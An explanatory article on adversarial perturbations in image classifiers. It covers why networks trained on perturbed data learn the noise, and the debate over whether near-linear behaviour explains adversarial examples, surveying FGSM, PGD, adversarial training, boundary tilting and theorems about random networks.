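# Overfitting to adversarial perturbations: why networks learn the noise instead of the data, and what the linearity hypothesis explains

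## What does it mean to overfit to a perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed from a model's gradients to change that model's output. The usual setting is image classification, where a pattern too faint for a person to notice can change a confident "dog" into a confident "cat". Most research concerns trained networks, where an attacker alters an image and the network misclassifies it. But researchers also add perturbations to training data to make networks resist attack, to learn what information the perturbations carry, or to spoil a dataset for anyone who scrapes it without permission.

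Training on perturbed images can leave a network nearly perfect on those images and poor on the same images without the perturbation. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) added a faint perturbation to every training image in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. They kept all the labels correct and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the perturbed images. It scored 12.77% on ordinary test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 92.11% for the same architecture trained on clean images. They then added randomly chosen perturbations from the training set to the test images, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the label that had gone with the perturbation. By this measure, the network scored 96.36%.

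In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) trained one network on each of three perturbed image datasets, then fed it the perturbations without the images. The networks still gave the right label for 95.15%, 93.00% and 72.98% of the test cases. Feng and colleagues concluded that the model "over-fits" to the noise, a natural but loose use of the term, and suggested that near-linear behaviour inside deep networks was the reason.

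### Attacks, budgets and adversarial training

A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an input $x$, here the list of an image's pixel values, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Its weights $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts. A loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on $x$ when the right label is $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is near zero when the classifier assigns $y$ a probability close to one.

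The aim of training is a low expected risk, which is the average loss over the whole distribution that the data come from. Because only a finite sample is available, training instead minimises the empirical risk, the average loss over that sample. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), defines the generalisation gap as the difference between the two. In the textbook sense, a network overfits when it does well on its sample and this gap is large.

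Ordinary training follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and holds the image fixed. An attack holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$. This gradient has one entry per pixel value, and each entry's sign shows whether raising that value raises or lowers the loss.

An attack also needs a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, which limits the size of the perturbation, and a norm to measure that size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L-infinity, so each colour value may move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image move by the full amount, the perturbation has an L2 length of about 1.74 (with pixel values scaled to run from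 0 to 1), so a tiny L-infinity budget still allows a fair amount of total change.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest attack in common use, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes one gradient and moves every input value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

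If the loss were exactly linear in the input, no other perturbation within the same L-infinity budget could raise it further. Real losses curve, so a stronger attack takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. This is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

If a value is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the edge of the allowed range. PGD-10 means PGD with ten steps. Both attacks have a targeted version, which replaces $y$ with a chosen wrong class and steps in the direction that lowers the loss for that class.

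Adversarial training is the standard defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the worst perturbation $\delta$ of each image. The outer minimisation trains the network on the perturbed images with their true labels. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with PGD or, with less computation, FGSM. The choice of attack affects the measured accuracy as well as the training, so a "robust accuracy" figure means little unless the attack is named. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven-step PGD (PGD-7), got 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0%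 under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

### Three procedures that share a description

"Training on adversarial noise" can describe three quite different experiments. Suppose the original image shows a dog.

| Procedure | How the perturbation arises | What the network sees | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | Recomputed at each training step against the current network, to raise its loss | Dog, plus whatever currently hurts the network most | Dog (true) |
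| Perturbation learning | Computed once against a different, finished network, towards a target class | Dog, plus a pattern that makes the other network answer "cat" | Cat (target) |
| Unlearnable examples | Computed once and then fixed, often so that the true label becomes easy to fit | Dog, plus a fixed pattern that goes with "dog" | Dog (true) |

Overfitting to a perturbation depends heavily on whether the perturbation stays fixed. A fixed pattern remains reliable throughout training. But in adversarial training, if the network starts to rely on a faint pattern, the next attack can reverse that pattern, at least when the attack is good enough to find it.

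The main experiment on perturbation learning comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image towards a target class $t$, relabelled it as $t$, and trained a new network on the results. Nearly the whole dataset looks mislabelled to a person. With random targets, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on clean, correctly labelled test images. They also chose targets by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was relabelled "cat". A network that learned this rule from the visible content would score close to zero on clean images, but theirs scored 43.7%. They explain this with non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on natural data but that a small perturbation can reverse. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports good clean test performance after training on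 a related non-robust dataset, whose images also appear mislabelled.

Unlearnable examples give the opposite outcome. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) replaced the min-max problem with a min-min one, searching for perturbations that lower the loss on the true label while a helper network trains alongside. Their stated aim was to make a later network learn to map noise, rather than images, to labels. ResNet-18 trained on such data reached 19.93% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94.77% after ordinary training.

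So a network trained on wrong labels recognised clean photographs far better than one trained only on right labels. The experiments used different architectures and made the perturbations differently, so the exact gap between 63.3% and 19.93% is not meaningful. But the ordering is still surprising, and it shows that "the network learned the noise" explains little unless we know what the noise contained and which label it was paired with.

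### Four test sets

The same trained network can look excellent or useless depending on the test data. Four kinds of test set recur in this literature:

- **Clean:** unmodified test images.
- **Same attack:** new images, with perturbations made in the way the training perturbations were made.
- **Other attack:** new images perturbed by a different method, for example PGD after FGSM training. The same method with a different budget or norm belongs here too.
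- **Perturbation alone:** the perturbation on a blank or random background, with no image underneath.

In Liu and colleagues' shuffled test, an answer counts as correct if it matches the label of the perturbation. If the image shows a ship and the perturbation comes from a frog, the correct answer is "frog". If the answers were scored by the image's label instead, nearly all of them would be wrong.

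Each pair of scores gives a gap with its own meaning.

| Gap | What a large gap indicates |
| --- | --- |
| Same attack above clean | The network relies on the perturbation |
| Same attack above other attack | Its resistance is specific to the training attack |
| Clean above other attack | It is vulnerable in the ordinary way |
| Perturbation alone above clean | The perturbation is enough, and the image adds little or misleads |
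| Same attack above perturbation alone | The image still contributes, or the perturbation works only in combination with an image |
| Perturbation alone above other attack | The other attack hides or overrides the pattern that the network learned |

Feng and colleagues' networks score higher on the perturbation alone than on clean images for all three datasets. Their lowest noise-only score is 72.98%. Their highest clean score is 54.2%, on a two-class subset of ImageNet where guessing gives 50%. Their clean score on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was 0.25%. Guessing would give 10%, so the network's predictions must have depended on the digits and been systematically wrong.

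In adversarial training, overfitting usually appears as a gap between accuracy under the training attack and accuracy under some other attack. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with a one-step targeted attack. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255 (the budget, $\varepsilon$), the network classified 73.9% of images correctly, almost its clean accuracy. Under the iterative version of the attack with the same budget, it classified 1.5% correctly. They also found that training with a single fixed $\varepsilon$ made networks robust only to that value, so they drew $\varepsilon$ at random for each training example.

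This gap can appear suddenly. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked a network during FGSM training and saw its accuracy under PGD-10 fall from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data). The network still resisted FGSM throughout, and its clean accuracy rose, so those two measures alone would not have revealed the problem.

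The two gaps can also occur together. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with large perturbations overfit to those examples, perform poorly on natural images and are not robust to PGD. They attributed this to label leaking, in which an attack that uses the true label encodes that label in the image.

### Memorising and taking a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish two kinds of feature that could both be called "overfitting" here. An overfitting feature works on the training examples but fails on new examples from the same distribution. A shortcut feature works on both and fails only when the distribution changes. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons using training pictures where the stars are always in the top right or bottom left and the moons are always in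 the other two corners. The network learns to classify by location, so it does very well on new pictures with the same layout, which it could not do by memorising the training pictures. Its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes swap places.

For a network trained on perturbed data, this distinction splits the total drop in accuracy into two parts:

$$A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{clean}} = (A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{same}}) + (A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{clean}})$$

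Here $A_{\text{train}}$ is accuracy on perturbed training images, $A_{\text{same}}$ is accuracy on new images perturbed in the same way, and $A_{\text{clean}}$ is accuracy on clean images. The first bracket is the generalisation gap, which memorising would widen. The second is the accuracy lost in moving from the perturbed distribution to the clean one. In Liu and colleagues' shuffled tests, which reassigned the perturbations at random, the network scored 96.60% on training images and 96.36% on test images, so the first bracket is about a quarter of a percentage point. The second is more than 83 points.

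Their network also got only 22.42% accuracy on clean versions of its training images. If it had memorised the photographs, this accuracy should have been high. It was about ten points higher than the accuracy on clean test images, which may reflect slight memorisation.

Liu and colleagues reused training perturbations, so their network might have memorised them. Feng and colleagues' result is evidence against this explanation, at least for their kind of noise. They built a generator network that produces noise for any image, so the noise in their test set was new. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) fitted a linear classifier to the perturbations from several methods and reached between 91.5% and 100% accuracy on the training set. The same kind of classifier reached only 49.9% on clean images. A model that can't fit even half of the clean training images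 is too weak to memorise the perturbations one by one, so perturbations with the same label must share a simple pattern.

On this reading, the network fails on clean images because they come from a different distribution than its training data. Huang and colleagues argue that noise that is identical across a class breaks the assumption that training and test data come from one distribution, because the noise is present only in the training data. Yu and colleagues similarly note that poisoning the training set makes clean test images out-of-distribution for the resulting network.

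The shortcut account fits some cases less well than others. Liu and colleagues ran the shuffled test on several other kinds of unlearnable data. With robust error-minimising noise, the network scored about 18% whether the underlying images came from the training set or the test set. That network may use the noise only in combination with the image it was made for, or it may have memorised more than the others, and the shuffled test does not distinguish between these explanations. Adversarial training can also produce a real generalisation gap called robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines while robustness on the training images still improves. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the network still classifies more than 95% of the affected test images correctly when they are clean.

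## Does linear behaviour explain adversarial examples?

Feng and colleagues drew on an older claim about why adversarial perturbations work when they suggested that near-linear behaviour lets a network fit noise so easily. The researchers who first reported these perturbations, in 2013, guessed that deep networks were extremely non-linear, with wrong answers scattered through image space in tiny pockets, near every image but almost never hit by chance. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the opposite. Their linearity hypothesis is that networks respond too linearly to their inputs, and that a linear response to thousands of inputs is enough to turn an invisible change into a wrong answer.

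### The dot-product argument

Consider a single linear unit with $n$ inputs and a weight vector $w$. Its output, or activation, is the dot product $w \cdot x$: multiply each input by its weight and add up the results. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the activation by a separate term:

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

Suppose no entry of $\eta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$. The largest increase comes from moving every input by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, so that $\eta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(w)$. Each product is then $\varepsilon |w_i|$, which is never negative, and nothing cancels:

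$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1 = \varepsilon m n$$

Here $\|w\|_1$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values, and $m$ is the mean of those values. The shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs $n$, while the budget $\varepsilon$ stays fixed.

For a CIFAR-10 image, $n$ is 3,072. With a budget of 8/255, the shift is about $96m$. If every weight has size $m$ and the perturbation uses random signs instead, the perturbation is just as large in every norm and just as hard to see, but about half of the products are negative and most of the sum cancels. The typical total is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about $1.7m$. The two perturbations differ only in direction, but the adversarial one produces a shift $\sqrt{n}$, or about 55, times as large. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved a general version of this for linear classifiers in *Analysis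 of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. Random noise has to be longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. This is why a classifier can tolerate camera noise and still fail under attack.

A linear unit's output depends on the image only through the single number $w \cdot x$, so a faint pattern that matches the weights can add more to that number than a vivid pattern that does not. Goodfellow and colleagues called this effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary carrier such as a photograph. It is accidental because the pattern the unit responds to came from training, not from anyone's design. An attacker can compute that pattern from the gradient.

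A deep network is more complex than a single linear unit, but most networks consist of nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. A ReLU, the most common activation function, passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions. Even sigmoid units, which have an S-shaped response, train best in the nearly straight middle of the S. If the whole network is close to linear around an image, its gradient there takes the place of $w$, and FGSM gives the best perturbation.

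### The evidence from 2014

On MNIST, FGSM raised the error rate of a shallow softmax classifier, which is a linear model with its outputs turned into probabilities, to 99.9%. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15%. The changes allowed on MNIST were large, up to 0.25 in either direction for each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits. These figures therefore show that the networks are fragile, but they don't show that the perturbations are invisible.

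A single gradient at one point was enough to find all these errors, which suggests that the loss is roughly linear within the budget. If the loss curved sharply there, the gradient would be a poor guide to the loss at the end of the step. The inference is a little loose, because a step can succeed on a curved surface as long as the loss ends higher than it started.

They also trained maxout networks on random noise, to check whether any noise of the right size would help. One network was trained with $\varepsilon$ randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and its error rate under FGSM was 86.2%. Another was trained with noise drawn uniformly from between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and its error rate was 90.4%. The error rate without noise was 89.4%, so neither kind of noise helped much, whereas training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%. Zero-mean noise has an expected dot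 product of zero with any weight vector, so it rarely makes an input much harder to classify.

If linearity causes adversarial examples, a much less linear model should respond to them differently. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. It got 55.4% of the perturbed digits wrong and had low confidence in its mistakes. But RBF networks generalise poorly to new images, and when the researchers tried to train deeper versions that could resist perturbation, the training error stayed high. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of linearity, because RBF networks differ from more linear models in many other ways.

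Their most interesting evidence is transfer, in which an image that fools one network often fools another, even one trained on separate data. The two networks also often pick the same wrong class. Random pockets of error would not match across networks like this. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on one task all come to resemble the linear classifier for that task. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. When both models were wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

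The gap between 84.6% and 54.3% supports the hypothesis. But 54.3% is still far above the 11% expected if guesses were spread evenly among the nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to a linear component in the RBF network, though they accepted that linearity did not explain every shared mistake. Some of the agreement may come from the digits themselves, since a badly drawn 4 looks like a 9 to almost any classifier.

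### Adversarial training for a linear model

In logistic regression, the simplest linear classifier, the worst perturbation has an exact formula, so adversarial training needs no search. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. Ordinary training minimises the average of $\zeta(-y(w \cdot x + b))$, where $b$ is a constant offset and $\zeta(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$ is close to zero when $z$ is very negative. The quantity $y(w \cdot x + b)$ is the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin by exactly $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$ and no more, so the adversarial version is:

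$$\min_{w,b} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \zeta\big(\varepsilon \|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\big)$$

This resembles L1 weight decay, a standard technique that adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss to keep weights small, but here the penalty is inside $\zeta$. Once the margin is much larger than $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, $\zeta$ is nearly flat and the penalty has almost no effect, whereas weight decay continues to penalize the weights. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments with maxout networks, a weight-decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer kept training error above 5%.

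The formula also shows that there are few ways to make a linear model more robust. Training can shrink its weights or shift them to more informative inputs, but the model's output cannot be flat around each training image and still differ between classes. A network with a hidden layer can in principle meet both conditions, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues thought deep networks were worth training this way.

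### Linear classifiers that resist attack

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the central step of the argument. The shift $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$ grows in proportion to $n$, but so does the ordinary activation $w \cdot x$, provided the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. Their ratio, which determines whether the answer changes, therefore stays constant.

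They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels. On each version they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation of L2 length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, or roughly 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The classifier was no easier to fool on the large images, even though they had more than 50 times as many dimensions.

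One weakness of the experiment is that enlarging an image turns each pixel into about 50 near-copies of itself, so the image's and the attacker's contributions to the activation grow together almost by construction. If the products $w_i x_i$ have mixed signs and largely cancel, $w \cdot x$ grows only like $\sqrt{n}$, as in the random-sign calculation above, and the attacker's advantage grows with dimension. So Tanay and Griffin are right that high dimension alone proves nothing, but it can still matter when the terms in the ordinary activation cancel.

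Their other counterexample is harder to explain away. They made two classes of 100×100 images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the black half grey, and by then a person would also be unsure of the class. Goodfellow and colleagues' formula still applies here. With 5,000 weights of size 1 and a budget of 8/255, the attack shifts the SVM's output by about 157, which is about 6% of the 2,500 needed to reach the boundary.

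Tanay and Griffin complained that nothing in the linear explanation predicts which problems will be fragile. Fawzi and colleagues had already supplied part of an answer. Let $\rho$ be the average L2 length of the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer. For two equally common classes with mean images $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, every linear classifier that makes no errors satisfies:

$$\rho \le \tfrac{1}{2} \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|_2$$

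(The bound has an extra term if the classifier makes errors.) An accurate linear classifier must therefore be fragile when the two mean images are close together. In the black-and-white example, the means are about 71 apart, so the bound allows considerable robustness.

In Fawzi and colleagues' own example, by contrast, a linear classifier is easier to fool than a quadratic one. Images in one class contain a vertical line, images in the other contain a horizontal line, and every pixel is very slightly brighter in the first class. A linear classifier cannot detect the line's orientation, but it can classify perfectly by adding up the pixels. A tiny change in brightness then fools it. A quadratic classifier can detect the orientation by multiplying pairs of pixels, so fooling it takes a visible change to the line. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples arise because classifiers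 are too inflexible for their task.

They found the same pattern on real digits. A linear SVM trained to distinguish 4s from 5s had a test error of 7.0% and a robustness $\rho$ of 0.08. An SVM with a narrow RBF kernel, which can produce curved boundaries, had an error of 0.5% and a robustness of 0.32. For comparison, the average distance from a digit to the nearest one of the other class was 0.72. The more flexible classifier was both more accurate and more robust, which fits Goodfellow and colleagues' view that too much linearity is harmful.

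### Boundary tilting

Fawzi and colleagues' bound is only an upper limit, and a linear classifier can be far more fragile than it requires. Tanay and Griffin's explanation is that the boundary between the classes can tilt. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, give the simplest construction. Natural images vary a lot along some directions in pixel space and hardly at all along others. Suppose they do not vary along a direction $u$ of length 1, so that $u \cdot x = 0$ for every natural image. Now add a large multiple of $u$ to the weights:

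$$w' = w + k u, \qquad w' \cdot x = w \cdot x + k (u \cdot x) = w \cdot x$$

Every natural image gets the same score as before, so the accuracy cannot change. But the distance from an image to the boundary is $|w \cdot x| / \|w'\|$, which shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows. The boundary tilts until it lies almost flat against the sheet of natural images, so a tiny step off the sheet can cross it.

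The variance along $u$ does not have to be zero. Tanay and Griffin considered normally distributed data whose variance along $u$ is a millionth of the variance along the direction the boundary tilts away from. They calculated that tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data.

The tilt is the angle between a linear classifier and the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose mean image is closer. Adversarial perturbations are as weak as they can be for a linear model when the tilt is zero degrees, and they can be arbitrarily strong when it is near 90 degrees.

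Tanay and Griffin attributed the boundary's tilt to ordinary overfitting. They replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white example with noise, so that no classifier could do better than 2.5% error on new data. With regularisation, which penalises large weights, the SVM's tilt was about 3 degrees. Without it, the SVM reached zero training error by using directions of very low variance to fit the corrupted images, and its tilt rose to about 87 degrees. The perturbations that fooled it were barely visible and looked like random noise, much like those that fool deep networks, even though this classifier was linear. On MNIST, weakening the regularisation increased the tilt from about 4 to 83 degrees, and the test error was lowest at an intermediate setting.

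But good test accuracy does not rule out a severe tilt. In another experiment, an SVM was trained on data rescaled so that every direction had the same variance, a common preprocessing step called whitening. Its test error was 1.5%, but a perturbation of length around $10^{-18}$ could change its answer. Whitening had magnified directions in which the original images barely varied.

Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of the same problem, and the 2018 experiments make this plausible. Tanay and colleagues edited the first layer of a fully connected network that read house numbers, so that it responded strongly to low-variance directions. Test accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median L2 length of a successful perturbation fell from 1.5 to 0.067. They also showed that tampering with as little as 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set could make state-of-the-art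 networks respond to an imperceptible signal of their choosing. So deep networks can have this weakness and acquire it easily, but neither experiment shows that it is the usual cause of their fragility. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, agreed with Tanay and Griffin. They trained logistic regression models to tell 3s from 7s and varied the precision of the weights, the starting point and the training method. They attacked each model with FGSM, using a perturbation limit of 0.1. FGSM is exact for a linear model, so a weak attack cannot explain the differences between the models.

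| Linear model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-bit weights, adversarial training | 97.0% | 18.8% |
| 1-bit weights, random starting point | 96.7% | 34.0% |
| 32-bit weights, adversarial training | 96.7% | 82.3% |
| 8-bit weights | 95.8% | 84.8% |
| 32-bit weights, ordinary training | 95.0% | 81.1% |
| Average 3 minus average 7, no training | 94.8% | 80.1% |

The most accurate model was also the most vulnerable, as Galloway and colleagues stressed, but the 32-bit model with adversarial training was nearly as accurate and lost much less under attack, so the table does not show a general trade-off. All six models are linear and have the same number of inputs, so neither linearity nor dimension can explain the spread from 18.8% to 84.8%.

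Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that overfitting could not explain transfer, in which different networks make the same mistakes. Galloway and colleagues replied that overfitting need not be random, and that oversized models trained on the same dataset by the same method may overfit in the same way. This is a reasonable explanation for models that share their training data, but it works less well for networks that were trained on separate images and still fooled by the same adversarial examples.

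### One gradient step on a random network

Even untrained networks can be fragile. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Shacham (2020) studied ReLU networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and each layer narrower than the one before. They proved that, with high probability, a perturbation of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ changes the sign of the output, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and that following the gradient finds it. For an image, this length equals the root-mean-square pixel value, so the perturbation's total length across all pixels is roughly the brightness of one typical pixel.

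Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one step is enough, and their proof runs directly through linearity. Their network has $k$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = \frac{a_1 \psi(w_1 \cdot x) + \cdots + a_k \psi(w_k \cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Here $\psi$ is the activation function, each $a_i$ is a random sign, and each $w_i$ is a random vector of length about 1. The input has length $\sqrt{d}$. The following argument applies when $\psi$ is smooth.

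1. The output $f(x)$ is typically of order 1, because the random signs make most of the sum cancel.
2. The gradient also has length of order 1, so a step of constant length along it can change the output by more than $|f(x)|$, if the slope holds up along the way.
3. The slope does hold up. Over a distance $R$, the gradient changes by only about $R/\sqrt{d}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

Bubeck and colleagues proved that a step of constant length, shorter than the input by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, changes the sign of the network's output, where $d$ is the number of inputs. ReLU needs a separate proof because it has a kink at zero. That proof covers networks somewhat wider than $d$ but not exponentially wide, and it shows that the same direction works across inputs. Bubeck and colleagues described their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity hypothesis.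 Montanari and Wu (2022) extended the analysis to more activation functions in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*.

These theorems were about fully connected networks, but most image classifiers are convolutional and apply the same small filters across the whole image. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, but did not show how to find them, and the distance from the original input was not the smallest possible. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that in their setting one gradient step changes the network's answer with probability at least 0.95, at a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, which is essentially optimal.

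Daniely and Mehalel's proof sketch resembles the earlier argument. Suppose the output is at most $a$, the gradient has length at least $C$, and the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. Then the slope stays at least $2C/3$, so moving that distance along the gradient changes the output by at least $4a/3$, which is enough to cross zero. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how much the layers widen, and a smooth activation function. This excludes ReLU, though they expect the result to hold for it too.

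The random-network results answer part of Tanay and Griffin's objection. With random weights, the ordinary activation is a sum of cancelling terms, so it stays small while the attacker's terms add up. But the weights of a trained network are not random, and training could make the network either more or less robust. Daniely's 2025 proof also reaches a result of this kind without near-linearity, using the geometric fact that in a high-dimensional space, nearly every point lies close to any set that fills a substantial share of the space.

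### Trained networks at medium distance

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) applied the idea to trained networks in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*. Following Bubeck and colleagues, they distinguish three distances from an image. Very close to the image, a ReLU network is exactly linear because no unit switches on or off. Far away, it is highly non-linear. The nearest adversarial examples lie at a medium distance, which the paper calls mesoscopic, and the dispute is about how the network behaves there.

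They proved a result for two-layer networks whose training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, a flat sheet within the space of all possible inputs. In directions perpendicular to the sheet, the trained network stays almost linear at the mesoscopic distance. This is because each gradient update changes the first-layer weights by a combination of training inputs, all of which lie in the sheet. The perpendicular part of the weights therefore keeps its random starting values, and the network behaves like a random one in those directions.

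This also connects the random-network theorems with boundary tilting. The data have no variance in the perpendicular directions, and a network that responds to those directions has a tilted boundary. Here the tilt is left over from the starting weights and doesn't require overfitting. But the proof assumes that the activation function is smooth and always has some slope, that only the first layer is trained, and that the data fit the subspace exactly. Photographs meet that last condition only approximately, if at all.

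The practical evidence comes from how attacks choose which wrong class to target. An ImageNet classifier has 999 wrong classes, and trying them all would take too much computation. AutoAttack, the standard attack for comparing defences, targets the nine classes that the network scores highest after its top choice. Melamed and colleagues instead ranked each candidate class by the gap between its score and the top score, divided by the length of the difference between the two scores' gradients. This ratio estimates how large a perturbation is needed to reach that class. In a linear classifier, this ranking finds the closest class exactly.

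On robust models for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR with 100 classes), Melamed and colleagues' attack, MALT, succeeded on every image where AutoAttack succeeded and on several more, and on ImageNet it was about five times as fast. In two of their examples, the class that worked was only 18th and 52nd in the network's own order of likelihood. MALT ranks the classes at the starting image, and that ranking would be of little use if the gradients changed completely on the way to an adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues also report that a linear approximation predicts a model's output after random or adversarial steps away from an image.

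A nearly linear network still has some curvature. MALT uses linearity to choose a target but then takes 100 small steps to reach it, recomputing the gradient each time. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was about ten percentage points less accurate under PGD-20 than under one-step FGSM, so curvature mattered for about a tenth of the images. Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network withstood a one-step attack but failed almost completely under the iterative version, so a linear approximation was useless for judging its robustness. Local linearity varies between networks, and some kinds of training destroy it.

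Melamed and colleagues cite several studies that count against blaming linearity itself, because constraints that made a network more linear also made it more robust. The dot-product formula explains how this can happen. For a nearly linear function, a perturbation changes the output by at most about $\varepsilon \|\nabla f(x)\|_1$, and the attack succeeds if this exceeds the margin. Even a perfectly linear network, for which the attack is easy to compute, can therefore be robust if its gradient is small enough.

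### Where the steep slopes come from

One possible cause of adversarial examples is that gradient descent averages features the network could keep separate. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, analysed data in $k$ clusters, divided between two classes, with cluster centres at right angles to each other. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns the average of the cluster centres in each class instead of giving separate units to separate clusters. An input from one cluster matches only one term of this average, but a perturbation can push against all the terms at once. The trained network therefore resists perturbations only up to a length of about $\sqrt{d/k}$, although robust networks that tolerate about $\sqrt{d}$ exist. When Li and colleagues labelled the individual clusters instead of just the two classes, training found a robust network. The ReLU units were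 the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the labels led the network to learn.

Another possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. Small changes to many features could then add up to a large false signal in another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension in small artificial networks, but expressed hesitation about extending this to real models. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. In their toy models, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet-18, they report only that adversarial training changes superposition. They do not report whether reducing superposition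 in a real network makes it more robust, which would be the most important test. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links superposition to adversarial vulnerability.

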